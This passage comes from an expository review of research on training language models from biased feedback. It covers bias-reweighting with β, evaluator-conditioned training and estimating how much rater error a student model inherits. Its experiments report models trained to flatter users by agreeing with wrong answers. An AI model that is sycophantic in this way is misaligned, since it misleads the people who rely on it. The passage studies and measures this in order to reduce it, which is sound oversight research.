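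| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers, β fixed at 1 | Correct answers, separate β for each judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When a quarter of the labels were correct and the rest were biased, the model trained with a fixed β was right less than 2% of the time. Training had again turned a majority preference into an almost universal one. Random weights and other fixed values of β did no better. On a smaller collection of 205 questions, the method scored 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for fixed values. It also beat the untrained model by 8.3 points, but this difference was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions.

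The method worked better when the language model that estimated D, the judge, could detect the bias. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β, but for the four where its accuracy was below 55%, they rose by one point at most. The correction seems to work only for biases that the judge can recognise. Overlap between judge and raters therefore matters too, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the raters will leave it in the data. Horter and colleagues did not measure overlap between any of the systems involved.

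They also used 20 checked examples of each bias to find the biases for which their judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those. They chose k and θ by testing how well different values separated correct preferences from biased ones. The method therefore needs some correct answers, although far fewer than the judgments it reweights. Applying it to real raters would probably be harder, because their biases are milder than the simulated ones and seldom labeled.

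### Describing the evaluator

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, keep the flawed feedback at full weight but add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt, such as how easily a user's opinion sways it. When people use the trained student, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any the student met in training. The aim is for the student to learn how answers depend on the evaluator, so that it can work out what the better one would want.

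In the first experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on political articles, each written from one of four viewpoints ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each training prompt included a label for the article's viewpoint, and the test prompts used the label "UNBIASED", which the model had not seen in training. For comparison, the researchers trained one model without labels and another with randomly assigned labels. A language model then judged whether each trained model treated the two sides of an issue even-handedly.

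The second experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and one-digit sums. A user proposed an answer, and the model had to say whether it was correct. The prompt gave the evaluator's suggestibility, s. If the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing. The value of s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training and was 0 in the test.

| Condition | Even-handed articles | Wrong agreement with the user | Accuracy on sums |
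|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with random labels | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Random labels did not help, so the improvement came from the labels' content, not the extra text. On the political articles, though, the labelled model recovered less than half of the even-handedness that training had removed. A developer with only biased articles would have done better on this measure by not training, although the untrained model also refused to answer more often. The judge came from the same model family as the model that wrote the training articles, which may have affected its ratings.

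On the sums, the average combines two different outcomes. Six of the nine training runs learned to follow the label closely, while the other three stayed sycophantic. The training data were also only partly misleading, because the model earned more by correcting the user than by agreeing whenever s was below 1. The labels let it separate these cases from the ones that rewarded flattery, so it had already practised honesty under fairly strict evaluators before it was tested with a stricter one. This is easier than moving from feedback that is always wrong to feedback that is right.

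Harris and colleagues assume that the student already knows what an unbiased or strict evaluator would want, but they don't test this before training. An overlap measurement might test it, for example by checking whether a probe can distinguish even-handed articles from slanted ones in the untrained model. It might also help explain why some runs failed, though differences in initial concepts can't be the reason in the sums experiment, where all nine runs began with the same base model. The developer also has to know the evaluator's flaw well enough to describe it in the prompt.

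### Two equally accurate rater pools

None of these trials uses overlap to choose between groups of human raters, but a hypothetical example shows what such a choice could achieve. Two pools of raters score answers, each with an average squared error of 0.20. Pool A tends to overrate long answers, while pool B tends to overrate whichever answer appears on the left of the screen. The student is given the text of the answers but not their screen positions, so it can represent length but not position.

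Suppose that pools A and B each have a squared error of 0.20, but 90% of pool A's squared error lies in directions that the student represents, compared with only 10% of pool B's. Under the assumptions of the projection theorem, with plenty of labels, the student inherits a squared error of 0.18 from pool A and 0.02 from pool B. Even if pool B's squared error were 1.00, five times pool A's, the student would inherit only 0.10 from it.

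It is unknown how often real raters differ this much. In a simulation by Li and Cai, supervisors' accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with their value to the student when their errors were spread evenly over all directions. The correlation fell to 0.34 when the errors had more structure. Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors resemble either case.

A developer could estimate the inherited shares as follows:

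1. Draw a random sample of the answers that each pool scored, and have experts score them too.
2. Subtract the expert's score from the rater's to get the error on each answer.
3. Record the student's representation of each answer before training, and fit a weighted sum of its directions to the errors.
4. Divide the average square of the fitted errors by the average square of all the errors.

Suppose length is the only direction that matters and the experts check 200 answers from each pool. With ordinary sampling error, the estimate of what the student inherits would usually fall between 0.16 and 0.20 for pool A and between 0.01 and 0.04 for pool B, which is enough to tell the pools apart.

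The estimate is much worse if the developer doesn't know which directions matter and includes many. With 100 directions and 200 answers, the fit also picks up chance patterns, and pool B's share would appear to be about 55% instead of 10%. With 200 directions, the fit could reproduce every error exactly, and both shares would come out as 100%. Testing the fit on answers that weren't used to make it would expose the problem but require more expert scores.

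Rare errors can also go unnoticed. If all the errors the student inherits from pool A come from a kind of answer that makes up 1% of the total, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing no such answers, which would make pool A look harmless. Li and Cai prove that this problem can persist even when the student's overall pattern of errors looks the same, because it depends on whether the sample covers the rare cases. A developer who suspects a particular kind of answer should therefore sample it more heavily and adjust the averages for the oversampling.

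An estimate that is correct for one student may be wrong for another. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* finds that how much supervisor error a student filters out is limited by the student's width or the number of inputs the supervisor labels, whichever is scarcer. So the shares may change when the developer collects more labels or moves to a larger model. They may also change if fine-tuning alters the student's representation.

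When training is cheap, developers can compare the pools without estimating these shares. They train one copy of the student on each pool's labels and look at where the two copies disagree. If s_A and s_B are the copies' outputs and f is the correct score, the difference between their average squared errors is

average of s_A² − average of s_B² − 2 × average of f(s_A − s_B)

Only the last average needs the experts' scores, since the first two can be computed without correct answers. For training that is linear in the labels, Li and Cai show that the expected loss from choosing a poor mix of supervisors is then at most v²d/n. Here n is the number of checked answers, d is the number of unresolved differences between the students, and v² is an upper limit on the average square of the experts' scores. With two pools, 200 checked answers and a v² of 1, the expected loss is at most 0.005, far below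 the 0.16 at stake in the example.

### Auditing labels instead

The simplest objection to measuring overlap is that developers could just check the labels. In the example, 200 expert scores would show that pool A overrates long answers, whatever the student's representation looks like. The developers could then retrain the raters, correct the scores or balance the data by length. Measuring overlap adds only a prediction of whether the student would have picked up the error, and a careful developer might fix the labels anyway. With enough expert scores, developers may not need the raters at all. In a simplified model, Li and Cai find that adding weaker supervisors beats training on expert labels alone only when expert labels are few relative to the task's complexity and some mix of the supervisors gets most of the answer right.

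Auditing works only if someone can tell which labels are wrong. On the hardest tasks, such as judging a long argument in a field where the AI is ahead of human experts, there may be nobody who can. Checkers make systematic errors even on easier tasks. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people who corrected labels that an AI system had filled in, on a task with objective answers. They had a weak tendency to save effort by reporting too few errors. Those with a favourable view of AI missed more of its mistakes, while those with a negative view made more unnecessary corrections but were more accurate overall. An expert who shares the raters' blind spot will approve their mistakes, so the estimate of inherited error will be too low.

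Developers can compare representations without knowing any correct answers, even on tasks that nobody can audit. The comparison could show which patterns in the raters' judgments a student can learn, and so where to use a limited number of expert checks. But it can't show whether a pattern is a mistake. If raters prefer long proofs and the student can recognise length, someone still has to find out whether the long proofs are better.
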